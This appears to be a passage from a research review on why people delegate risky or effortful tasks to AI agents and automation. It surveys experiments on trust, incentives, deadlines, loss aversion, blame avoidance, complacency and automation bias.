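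Each student completed three missions with three versions of the adviser. One assumed that the student's priorities matched its own fixed weights. Another estimated the student's weights to predict their behavior but still based its advice on its own. The third estimated the student's weights and then adopted them.

The program estimated the weights from the student's choices. It began with a range of possible health weights and assigned a probability to each. When a student sent the robot after the program had advised against it, for example, the program raised the probability of the higher health weights. It learned less when a student accepted its advice, because it assumed that people with high trust would do so regardless of their priorities. This precaution is sensible because a student who accepted everything without thinking would otherwise seem to share the program's initial priorities.

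In the first experiment, with 30 students, the researchers started the program with an estimate from earlier participants. Adopting each person's weights made almost no difference to agreement or trust. Students agreed with all three versions at about 35 or 36 of the 40 sites, and their average trust was between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they were less willing to rely on the adaptive version in future than on the simplest one. Bhat and colleagues suggest that its small adjustments may have made it less predictable.

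The second experiment, with 24 students, started the program with no information about what people wanted. Now the adaptive version did much better.

| Second experiment | Fixed weights, no learning | Learns weights, keeps its own | Learns and adopts weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Sites where the student followed the advice (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
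| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Performance (0 to 100) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The differences in trust, agreement and workload were statistically significant, but the difference in performance was not. Bhat and colleagues explain that the students could usually decide from the drone's report alone and made much the same choices whichever adviser they had. The adaptive program learned those choices and began to recommend them. Agreement was higher because the program adapted to the students, so it is not a sign that they had handed over more of the decision.

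An adviser that repeats a person's own preferences may be pleasant to work with but not much help. The performance score in these experiments combined the soldier's remaining health and the remaining time according to each student's stated priorities, so a reckless student could score well by being fast. A real rescue service would want to know whether those priorities were acceptable. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for a middle course between full agreement with the person and none.

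The simulations suggest that shared priorities matter most when danger is high. With threats at 30% of sites, people and advisers with different priorities still worked together fairly well, but at 70% a mismatch sharply reduced trust. The students' task was closer to the high-danger case, with threats at 57.5% of sites. No students did the task at low danger, so the comparison between high and low danger comes only from the simulations.

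### Higher stakes and the cost of thinking

People also hand over work because doing it themselves takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a rule for when a rational person accepts an AI's answer:

Delegating to an AI is worthwhile when its chance of being right is at least the person's own chance minus a margin. That margin is the effort the person would save, measured in the same units as the rewards, divided by the sum of the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

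If a right answer earns six pence, a wrong answer loses nothing, and thinking about a question feels like losing a penny, then thinking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than one sixth. The person will therefore accept the answer of an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than they are, even though they know they could do better. An employer who needs accurate answers would call this over-reliance, although the employer's own pay scheme makes it reasonable.

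The rule concerns advice, but it extends naturally to dangerous tasks. An operator who does a hazardous subtask personally faces danger as well as effort, so they have more reason to delegate and should be willing to accept a less capable agent than if only effort were at stake.

If the rule holds, higher stakes should make people more selective, because the effort becomes small compared with the reward. This happened to some extent in Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro's *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In some conditions, participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got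 nothing for declining.

In the fourth experiment, which reminded people of the payments before every question, those with access to the AI consulted it for 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They declined only 8% of the time, up from 2%, while people without the AI declined 41% of the time when money was at stake.

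With equal rewards and penalties, answering makes sense only if the chance of being right is above 50%. At 16% accuracy, the people with the AI lost about six cents per question and would have lost nothing by declining. The payments made them a little more careful, but most still badly overestimated how likely their answers were to be right. This result depends on the AI being wrong, because with an accurate AI, answering nearly every question would have paid well.

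Higher stakes had the opposite effect in Johnson's *Raising the Stakes* (2025). The 52 participants looked at images of imaginary creatures and diagnosed a made-up bone disease, first alone and then with an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus, which shrank if their accuracy fell below 75% and disappeared at 60%. The other could earn £4.50, but that bonus shrank below 90% and disappeared at 75%. This group also read that the disease was life-threatening.

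The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but followed the AI's wrong advice more often, which is strange because they had less to gain from copying it. A participant who copied every answer would have been right 70% of the time, which would have earned none of the bonus in the high-stakes group and most of it in the other group.

Johnson suggests that participants were unsure of their own judgment and that pressure led them to defer, perhaps to share responsibility. The disease's description and the bonus changed together, so either could be the cause. The 90% accuracy target may also have mattered. The film questions penalized each wrong answer and let people avoid answering, but Johnson's participants had to answer every time and could not tell how close they were to the target. With 52 people and a fairly small effect, this experiment is weaker evidence than Marcoccia and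 colleagues' much larger ones.

In a third experiment, described in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants earned 50 cents for each right answer, and in one condition they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. The penalty led them to spend 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed.

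When people must choose between two answers and can't decline, a penalty can't change which answer is the better choice. It can only encourage them to think harder, which doesn't help much when they can barely tell real reviews from fake ones. They are right about 55% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

### Deadlines

Time limits have a more consistent effect than money. In another condition, Haduong and Smith gave participants 30 seconds per review and paid them only for right answers given in that time. Participants had averaged about 30 seconds without a limit, but with one they rushed and took about 20. They also became worse at using the AI's advice, especially when it came with a written explanation. One participant described going along with the AI in the timed cases and looking for typos in the others.

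In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with AI advice in pathology, average dependence on the advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure (p=0.017). This modest increase is in the direction that Holstein and colleagues' rule predicts. A deadline makes each second more valuable, so people give up more when they spend time working something out themselves.

The aircraft game also had a deadline, and it rewarded players for every second left over. Checking what the agent was doing took time away from flying, so the time bonus may have discouraged monitoring as well as encouraged people to take risks. A version that rewarded only health and identifications would help separate the two effects.

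### Paying people to do the work themselves

If people defer to AI because thinking takes effort, paying them for that effort should make them defer less. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they could accept the AI's answer or classify it themselves.

The first group earned six pence for every right answer. The second earned three pence, plus another three if they had chosen to solve the photograph themselves. The third group also earned three pence, but could get six more for solving photographs on which the AI had low confidence.

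| | Standard pay | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed, of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced direct acceptance, but many people in the second group chose to solve a photograph and then entered the answer the AI had already given them. Participants said they did this for the money. Counting only how often people pressed "accept" would therefore greatly exaggerate how much more independent the bonus made them.

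Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved accuracy and the general bonus reduced it. The evidence is weaker than one would expect from their very small p-values. The differences are about one percentage point, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people per group they would not be statistically significant in an ordinary test. The paper's weighted analysis appears to treat the data as if there were many more participants.

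The targeted bonus did look more useful on photographs that people usually classify better than the AI. Accuracy on these was 57.3%, compared with 49.9% under standard pay. The idea is promising but needs a larger test. It also requires an AI whose confidence predicts its errors well, and participants who received the bonus reported a heavier mental load.

### When failed attempts cost little

When a contest has no penalty for failure, people may keep giving an agent a task it has already failed. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) observed this at a live 24-hour event where teams had to break into deliberately vulnerable systems and find a hidden piece of text. Each of the 17 challenges was worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points, and a team that failed to solve one lost only the time it had spent.

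The researchers gave 41 of the 95 contestants an AI assistant and analyzed 2,299 messages. Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with it by trial and error, and most also planned to check its suggestions. During the contest, the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this".

Some of the weakest teams did this repeatedly with the same challenge. The tactic succeeded 13% of the time, versus 27% for novices' tasks overall. Tang and colleagues compare it to playing a slot machine, because each try took little effort and might bring a large reward.

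Repeating a request can be reasonable. If each try had an independent 13% chance of success, five tries would give about a 50% chance of solving the challenge. But these contestants usually repeated the request in the same conversation without adding anything, so the assistant was likely to continue with the same wrong approach. The comparison with 27% also makes repetition look a little less effective than it is, because people probably resorted to it on the challenges they found hardest.

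Participants also acted quickly on the assistant's suggestions. Most had said they preferred to understand a command before running it, but the median time between a suggested command and the participant's reply with the result was 23 seconds, and participants rejected fewer than 1% of commands after reviewing them. The worst likely result in the contest was a wasted minute, but the same habit would be much more dangerous on a company's live systems, where an agent's command can delete a customer database.

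Delegating whole challenges was not a bad strategy in itself. The researchers also let AI agents attempt the contest without human help. The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 points. That would have placed it second among the human teams, and its computing cost less than $100. The agent could plan over many steps, install its own tools and test its ideas directly. Many contestants had access to the same model but gave it too little information and passed its commands back and forth by hand. Tang and colleagues conclude that the people were often the bottleneck.

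No one in the contest delegated a physically dangerous task, and the agent lost nothing if it failed. But a similar pattern could arise with hazardous subtasks if the robots are cheap and the organization counts only successes. An operator might send one robot after another into the same hazard, because each loss is small and the score leaves losses out.

### Four scoring rules and the behavior they reward

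A designer can score operators in several ways to encourage them to share danger sensibly. The table applies four of these methods to the aircraft participant who could lose four health points to finish 30 seconds early.

| Scoring rule | When the attempt is worthwhile | Behavior it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Points for each part of the job | When the extra parts earn more than the damage costs | Taking the easier dangers and leaving the rest to the agent |
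| A bonus only for finishing everything | When the chance of finishing is above 62% | Staying out entirely, or pressing on once the end is near |
| A prize for the top fifth | At almost any chance, if a steady score would lose | Gambling by those who are behind |
| A limit of three lost health points | Never | Staying within the limit, whatever the time saved |

Additive scores are the easiest to reason about because each danger can be valued separately in points. If the game had awarded 35 points for a weapon instead of 5, and nothing for time, a participant would have gained by identifying any weapon they could identify while losing less than half a health point on average. They could have stopped at any time and kept the points they had earned.

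A completion bonus makes the last part of a task unusually valuable. For example, a participant might have lost four health points and need one more weapon for a 450-point bonus. The earlier damage is lost either way, and five more points of damage would cost only 350. Going in would therefore raise the score, even if it left the aircraft one health point from destruction. A player could have good reason to avoid danger at the start of the round and still accept a great deal of it at the end.

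Tournaments reward different behavior depending on a person's position. Someone far ahead of the cut-off should protect the lead and let the agent take the risks, while someone slightly behind should gamble. Two people with the same skill and the same view of the agent might therefore divide the danger with it in opposite ways. This makes a tournament a poor way to measure how much danger people are willing to hand over.

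A hard safety limit removes some of these trades. If losing a fourth health point voids the round, no amount of saved time can make up for it. But a limit alone gives people no reason to avoid damage below it, and they may feel free to lose all three permitted points. Adding a penalty for each lost point would give them a reason to avoid that damage. Participants who can't predict the damage exactly would also have to stay well below the limit, so they would probably delegate more.

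The bomb-disposal principle of always sending a robot into danger is close to a hard limit. Under this rule, technicians don't have to weigh a few minutes' delay against a small chance of death, which people may do badly under time pressure. Technicians who always send the robot may simply be following the rule, whatever they think of the robot and however closely they watch it.

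## Why some people hand over nearly all the risk and others keep some

Participants in the aircraft game all played under the same scoring rules, but some left every weapon to the agent while others went after several themselves. What they had read about the agent explains part of the difference, but people who had read the same description also differed. Researchers have suggested several other causes. People may compare their trust in the agent with their confidence in themselves, or respond to how dangerous the task is. They may hold different beliefs about what the agent can do and how much risk it will take. Some may hate losing what they have or giving up control, and some may want to avoid blame.

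### Trust compared with self-confidence

One explanation comes from papers that the human factors researchers John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992 and 1994. As Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) summarize it in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, operators are more likely to rely on a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Two people who trust an agent equally may therefore hand over different amounts of risk. For example, a nervous beginner might give an agent all the dangerous work, while a skilled pilot might keep some of it.

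A recent experiment supports this account. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people were given 30 items that involved checking grammar, planning day trips and answering questions about pictures. They either answered each item themselves or let a simulated AI answer for them. They also repeatedly rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability.

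When the researchers analyzed both ratings together, ten more points of belief in the AI raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and ten more points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. The two effects nearly cancel out, as expected if people weigh one against the other. But the researchers did not experimentally change self-confidence, so something else could explain the pattern. A tiring task, for example, might make people both less confident and more eager to save effort. Confidence also had no clear effect on the first choice in each task.

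A US Army study found no link between trust and the use of automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In five-minute trials, the aviators handled four subtasks at once on a computer. They could switch on automation for any subtask at any time, and a prompt suggested it when their performance slipped.

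Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust automation nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted whether they switched it on or how long they left it running. Their choices did vary by subtask: they automated resource management in 59 of 68 cases and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators automated the first two more often because those subtasks need constant attention.

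This is weaker evidence against Lee and Moray than it may seem, because their account compares trust with self-confidence and the Army researchers did not ask about self-confidence. If the aviators were more confident in their own handling of communications than of resource management, Lee and Moray's account would predict much the same pattern. The trust questionnaire also covered the automation as a whole, although the aviators made a separate decision for each subtask.

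The sample also had only 17 people, so a correlation between a personal trait and behavior had to reach almost 0.5 to be statistically significant. Biswas and colleagues had fourteen times as many participants and did find that people with more general trust in automation delegated more.

In the Army study, the same people delegated most of one job and little of another, so full delegation may sometimes depend more on the task than on the person. Differences between tasks cannot explain why people in the aircraft game, who all faced the same task, delegated different amounts.

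### How dangerous the task is

In two experiments that varied the danger, people generally relied on automation less when someone could get hurt. In the first, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (*How Can I Trust You?*, 2025) put 40 drivers in a simulator with a car that steered itself. The drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. They first drove in sunshine. On the second drive, it rained heavily and the car swerved slightly toward the lane marking four times. The researchers also told the drivers that half their pay depended on how well this drive went, although everyone received full pay.

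Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 on a seven-point scale. Drivers took control an average of 3.3 times on the risky drive, compared with 1.3 on the safe one, and the share of time they spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%.

Everyone did the safe drive first, so the order may have affected the comparison. Ebinger and colleagues argue that trust usually grows with practice, so the order should have weakened the effect they found. This is reasonable, but it doesn't address the swerving, which gave drivers evidence that the car steered badly. They may have taken over because the car seemed less capable, regardless of how bad they thought a crash would be.

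Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*, varied the danger and the machine's ability separately. At RWTH Aachen University, 43 people each made 108 decisions about whether to deliver a package automatically or manually. Manual delivery never failed. The automated vehicle was 60%, 80% or 100% reliable, and participants could see its record on the screen. The researchers alternately set the profit from manual delivery 10% above or below the expected profit from automation, so someone who cared only about money would have chosen automation about half the time.

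| What an accident could harm | How often people chose automation |
|---|---|
| Only the machine | 64.2% |
| Other people's property | 72.8% |
| People | 36.4% |
| People and property | 42.0% |

Participants said in interviews that no amount of money could justify injuring someone. They also said property damage hardly mattered to them, but this doesn't explain why they automated more when property was at risk than when only the machine was.

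Reliability mattered even more than danger. The Aachen participants chose automation 27% of the time when it was 60% reliable, 45% at 80% and 89% at 100%. The Army aviators used automation equally often whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Perhaps both levels were good enough for them, as Ranes and colleagues suggest. The aviators also had to notice the difference while handling four subtasks, whereas the Aachen participants could read it off the screen.

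The Aachen game was hypothetical and unpaid, so people may have found it easy to put safety ahead of profit. Delegating also did not protect the participant in either experiment. Accidents in the delivery game threatened bystanders, and participants could protect them by choosing manual delivery.

Both results are therefore a poor guide to the aircraft game or bomb disposal, where sending the machine keeps the person safe. A direct test would vary how much damage the weapons do to the participant's aircraft while keeping the agent's sturdiness the same.

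### Beliefs about ability and appetite for risk

People also decide how much to delegate by judging what an agent can do and what it will try to do. Xie and colleagues studied both judgments in an online game with 400 participants. A drone searched for targets in one of two places, and the place with more targets often had worse weather and a lower chance of success. Participants could let the drone choose the place or give up three points to choose it themselves. Half believed they were working with a robot and half with another person, but the same software made the choices for both groups.

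The software came in four versions, combining high or low ability with a bold or cautious approach. Participants worked out these traits fairly well. At the end, 52% to 70% of the robot group, depending on the version, picked the right description out of four.

Participants delegated more to a drone they considered capable. Seeing the drone as bold made people more willing to delegate if they would have chosen the riskier place themselves, and less willing if they preferred the safer one. A statistical model that included ability, boldness and the match between the drone's boldness and the participant's own preference predicted decisions much better than a model with overall trust alone. Participants who thought their partner was human reported more trust in it but did not delegate significantly more often.

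In the search task, participants rated the drone after choosing and seeing the result, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choices. The match in boldness may also work differently when the agent bears the danger. A person who is careful with their own aircraft may welcome an agent that takes more risks with its own.

#### How beliefs change with experience

Two people can see the same agent succeed and fail and still form different opinions of it. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) modeled how this happens in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*. They used an earlier version of the University of Michigan search task, with 45 participants and 100 houses. After every house, participants rated their trust in the drone's advice about the armored robot.

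The model keeps a running total of good and bad experiences, and on average

trust = good total / (good total + bad total).

Advice counts as good if following it led to a better result than doing the opposite would have. Each piece of good advice adds a fixed amount to a person's good total, and each piece of bad advice adds a different fixed amount to their bad total. The starting totals and the amounts added vary from person to person.

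Suppose someone starts with totals of 5 and 5, and that good advice adds 1 to the first total while bad advice adds 3 to the second. A single piece of bad advice lowers their trust from 0.50 to 5/13, or about 0.38, and they need three pieces of good advice to get back to 0.50. Someone who starts with totals of 50 and 50 drops only to about 0.49 after the same mistake.

The researchers sorted participants into three groups according to their average trust and how well the model predicted it. "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust that closely matched the model's predictions. "Disbelievers" were just as predictable, but their trust was low. "Oscillators" changed their ratings so quickly that the model predicted them poorly. Disbelievers had expected less of automation from the start and were less extroverted than oscillators. Oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision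 makers.

The paper does not report how often each group sent the robot, so the groups may not be types of delegator. A disbeliever could have ignored the drone's advice and sent the robot to every house, delegating fully while trusting the adviser very little. The three groups had only 45 people in total, so the personality differences between them may not appear in a larger sample.

Biswas and colleagues measured how quickly people revise their beliefs. They compared participants with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far new evidence should shift a belief. In this experiment, the formula gives

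change in belief = (result − current belief) / (weight of the starting belief + results seen so far).

The result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The weight is how many earlier results the starting belief counts as. Suppose a person thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and gives that belief the weight of ten results. If the AI's first answer is wrong, the belief should fall by 0.70/11, or 6.4 percentage points. Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula required, which would be about 3.3 points in this example.

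People revise their beliefs slowly, so their first impressions of the AI last, and those impressions varied a great deal. For each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation, people's starting estimate of the AI's accuracy was about eight percentage points higher. Someone who scored 4 would therefore expect the AI to be right about 17 percentage points more often than someone who scored 2, before either had seen it do anything.

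People also carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Those whose belief was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next about three points higher, even though the AI's accuracy varied by task, from 30% on grammar to 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After working with an excellent navigation program, an operator may expect too much of a program that avoids weapons.

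The half-speed estimate depends on how the researchers calculated the weights. They asked participants how much one right or wrong answer would change their minds. People who overstated this would later seem slow, even if they revised their beliefs sensibly.

A frightening failure can change trust much faster. On a third drive in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by about a third after the first failure, whether it came early or late in the drive. Among drivers who experienced the failures early, trust recovered fully before the 15-minute drive ended. How much risk someone is willing to hand over may therefore depend on how recently they saw the agent fail.

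### Dislike of loss and the wish for control

Loss-averse people, who give losses more weight than equal gains, may delegate everything even if they don't think highly of the agent. In the earlier example from the aircraft game, earning a 450-point time bonus meant taking 280 points of damage. A participant who counts every lost point double would treat that damage as 560 points, which is more than the bonus, and would leave the weapons to the agent even if they were certain to finish in time.

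*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), another Georgia Tech study, found some signs of loss aversion in a naval battle game. The 26 participants divided five aircraft between attack and defense once a minute. One AI adviser made recommendations about attack and another about defense. Each game lasted up to seven minutes, and players saw their final score only at the end.

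Players moved toward more defensive strategies after heavy defeats than after big wins (p=0.043), but the difference was not significant after milder results. Scores depended mainly on when players sent out their defenders, yet after a bad game many delayed their attack and left their defense unchanged.

An operator could make the same mistake with an agent. A pilot who stays too long near a weapon and takes heavy damage might conclude that they should never approach weapons, and so hand them all to the agent, when they only needed to leave sooner. An observer would find this hard to distinguish from a strong dislike of loss.

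The naval experiment is only suggestive. The lowest scores mostly came in the hardest games, and any game that followed a hard one was easier. Players may therefore have changed strategy partly because the enemy had changed. Parakh and Feigh identified the best strategy from the experiment's scores but had no proof that it was optimal. The players also commanded all of the aircraft and risked none of their own safety, so playing defensively did not mean handing danger to an agent.

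In the Army study, automation stayed on longer when the aviators had started it themselves than when they had followed a prompt. Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that people value being in charge, though one might expect the wish for control to make people keep more of the work. A simpler explanation is that prompts appeared only after performance had slipped, so prompted automation may have started later and had less of the five minutes left to run.

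People who want control can keep it while staying out of danger. The document group in the aircraft game did this, and even the micromanagers could direct the agent's every move from a safe distance. A strong desire for control probably explains how people command an agent better than it explains how much risk they hand over.

### Avoiding blame

People may also delegate so that a bad result seems less like their fault. The experiments on this involved money and blame, not physical danger.

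Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave 5,639 participants across two studies a choice between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A for seven children. In most conditions, the researchers actually paid one donation in ten. Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it, either to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group.

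In the first study, 17% of people delegated when they could hand the choice to an AI, and about 7% did when they could hand it to a person. In the second, 28% delegated to an AI and 18% to a person. If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should do so more when the choice has real consequences. Delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% for hypothetical donations to 29.7% for real ones, but delegation to a person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%.

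People who could delegate to an AI also rated its moral ability slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5) than when it was not (2.63). Among people who could delegate only to another person, the rating stayed at 2.47. Hüholt and Szech conclude that some participants talked themselves into a better opinion of the AI to justify giving it an unpleasant decision. If they are right, high trust in an agent can be a result of wanting to delegate as well as a cause of it.

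The participants' explanations only partly fit this. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. The effect on the ratings was also small, and more than 70% of people made the decision themselves even when they could leave it to an AI.

Delegating to a machine can reduce blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), 149 people solved visual puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. The agent was a person for some participants and a program for others. The affected participants could then use money to reward or punish whoever had made the choice. When the result was bad, they were more lenient toward people who had delegated to a machine than toward people who had delegated to a human. When it was good, they rewarded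 delegators about as much as people who had relied on their own work.

Participants did not take advantage of this. They delegated to the machine no more often than to a person, which is the main reason to doubt that blame drives much delegation. However, they knew more about the agent than the people choosing between donations did, because Feier and colleagues showed them how often it made mistakes and gave the machine the same error rate as the humans. This left less room for the wishful beliefs that Hüholt and Szech describe.

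Fear of blame probably doesn't explain why some players delegated fully in the aircraft game, because the only penalty for a bad round was a low score. It could matter more on a real mission, where a pilot has to explain the loss of an aircraft to a commander.

### Telling the causes apart

Suppose three participants in the aircraft game leave all of the team's weapon identifications to the agent, each for a different reason. The first thinks the agent flies better than it does. The second underestimates their own flying. The third judges the agent's flying and their own correctly but can't bear to see their own aircraft damaged.

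Researchers could distinguish these participants by giving them extra rounds with one change at a time. The agent would have to be weaker than it seems, because otherwise nobody could be overestimating it.

| Reason for full delegation | Change that should lead the person to take on some weapons |
|---|---|
| Too much trust in the agent | Show them the agent's true record |
| Too little confidence in themselves | Show them their own true record from practice |
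| Fear of loss | Describe the health bonus as points they earn, starting from zero, instead of points they lose, starting from 700 |

Showing people their own record would change their behavior only if they had underestimated themselves. Pilots who already know they perform poorly should keep delegating.

The new description of the health bonus would leave every final score the same, so any change in behavior would come from how people feel about losses. The new wording might be too weak to change behavior. Hüholt and Szech tried a similar change, asking some people which donation to give and others which to destroy, and found no significant difference in how often they delegated, although those participants had nothing of their own to lose.

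Removing the penalty for damage would be a stronger change, but it would also alter the best strategy, because even a participant with no special dislike of loss would then have good reason to go after the weapons.

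## Complacency and automation bias

Operators who hand dangerous work to an agent may stop watching it. Human factors researchers have studied such lapses for decades, mostly in aviation, and distinguish complacency from automation bias. Complacency means monitoring automation less than a stated standard requires, and so missing its failures. Automation bias means following automated advice, or taking the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong, instead of looking for evidence.

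A pilot may be complacent if they hardly glance at the autopilot's readings during a busy descent and so miss that it is holding the wrong altitude. It is automation bias when a pilot shuts down an engine because of a warning, without checking the engine's gauges. The two overlap, since someone who treats the lack of an alarm as proof that all is well has usually stopped monitoring too.

Complacency is easy to confuse with trust. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) expect people who trust a machine more to check it less, but note that other tasks can draw people's attention away from a machine even when they trust it little. An inspector may also trust a machine completely and still check it every hour because the job requires it.

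Merritt and colleagues also gave questionnaires to 475 people online. Attitudes toward monitoring predicted how often people said they would check automation in imagined situations, even after the researchers controlled for general readiness to trust machines. The correlation was 0.42, so these attitudes explained about 18% of the variation. Part of the link is probably due to overlap between the questionnaires, which asked about much the same thing, and the researchers did not observe anyone monitoring a real machine.

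Complacency appears mainly when people have other work to do and shift their attention to it, so laziness is also a poor description of it. Someone who misses a failure while steering, managing fuel and answering the radio is working hard, and may even have their priorities right if the machine hardly ever fails.

### The work that automation leaves to people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why designers keep creating this problem. Designers automate a job because they consider people slow and unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not automate. People are then often left to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and they do both badly.

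Bainbridge drew on laboratory research that found even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Operators also lose skills they don't use. They need those skills most when they take over from the automation, because by then something unusual has gone wrong.

Checking the machine's decisions is also hard. A company installs a computer because the computer can weigh more information than the operator, or weigh it faster, and then asks the operator to confirm that the computer is right. In the time available, the operator can often judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice on the job.

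Relying too much on automation is only one of the ways in which people and machines can fit together badly. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), separated four cases:

- Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off.
- Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions.
- Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often after too many false alarms.
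- Abuse is automating a job without proper regard for how people will then perform.

Designers and managers are responsible for abuse, which can cause misuse and disuse. A manager who gives one person twenty machines to watch makes misuse likely, whoever that person is. Disuse may have occurred in the aircraft game, where some players avoided Auto mode because they did not understand it.

### Missing failures when busy

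Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran the first experiment to measure complacency directly, reported in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). A few dozen people without pilot training used a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a moving target and managed fuel by hand, while automation watched a set of gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to step in when it missed one.

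For some participants, the automation caught a constant 87.5% of malfunctions, and for others a constant 56.25%. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. People with constant automation detected about 33% of its failures, while those with variable automation detected about 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, monitoring was the participants' only task, and they detected nearly all the failures whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable.

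Operators can miss failures when they have too little to do, which was Bainbridge's worry, or too much, as happened in this experiment. The participants had only half an hour at a simulator to get bored, so a night shift in a control room might produce a different result. A missed malfunction also harmed nothing outside the simulation.

### Following a wrong aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do.

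The students faced 100 events over about 67 minutes. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong recommendation on six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid might make these errors but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

An error of omission is missing an event because the aid did not announce it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence, or without checking it. Students made this error an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter of them made it all six times.

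On average, these students underestimated the aid. They believed that it announced 81% of events and gave correct directions 82% of the time, when both figures were 94%. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes an "overtrust account" of the bias, in which people trust the machine too much, from a "cognitive heuristic account", in which they use its output as a mental shortcut. The students' estimates fit the heuristic account better, because people can take a shortcut they know to be unreliable in order to save effort.

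Students with the aid still did better on average, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They responded correctly to about eleven more events where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed. If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would stop raising the average once it failed on about one event in five. But the average counts all events equally, and catching eleven more minor faults may not make up for missing six more engine fires.

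As in the 1993 experiment, the students faced no danger themselves and had little reason to care about a missed gauge beyond wanting to do well.

### An explanation based on attention

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought the two lines of research together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They argue that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people divide their attention. When manual tasks compete with an automated one, people attend to the manual tasks because those suffer immediately if neglected, while the automated task usually gets done without their attention.

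Complacency also reinforces itself, because an operator who skips a check and sees nothing bad happen has less reason to make the next one. Parasuraman and Manzey call this learned carelessness. It continues until the machine fails, and by then the operator may not know enough about the situation to notice the failure or recover from it. How quickly it develops depends on the person, the workload and the machine's reliability.

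Eye-tracking studies that Merritt and colleagues review support the role of attention. Operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the automated part of the display than operators who caught them. But two attempts to fix this by moving that part to the center of the screen failed, so people can apparently miss what a display shows even when it is right in front of them.

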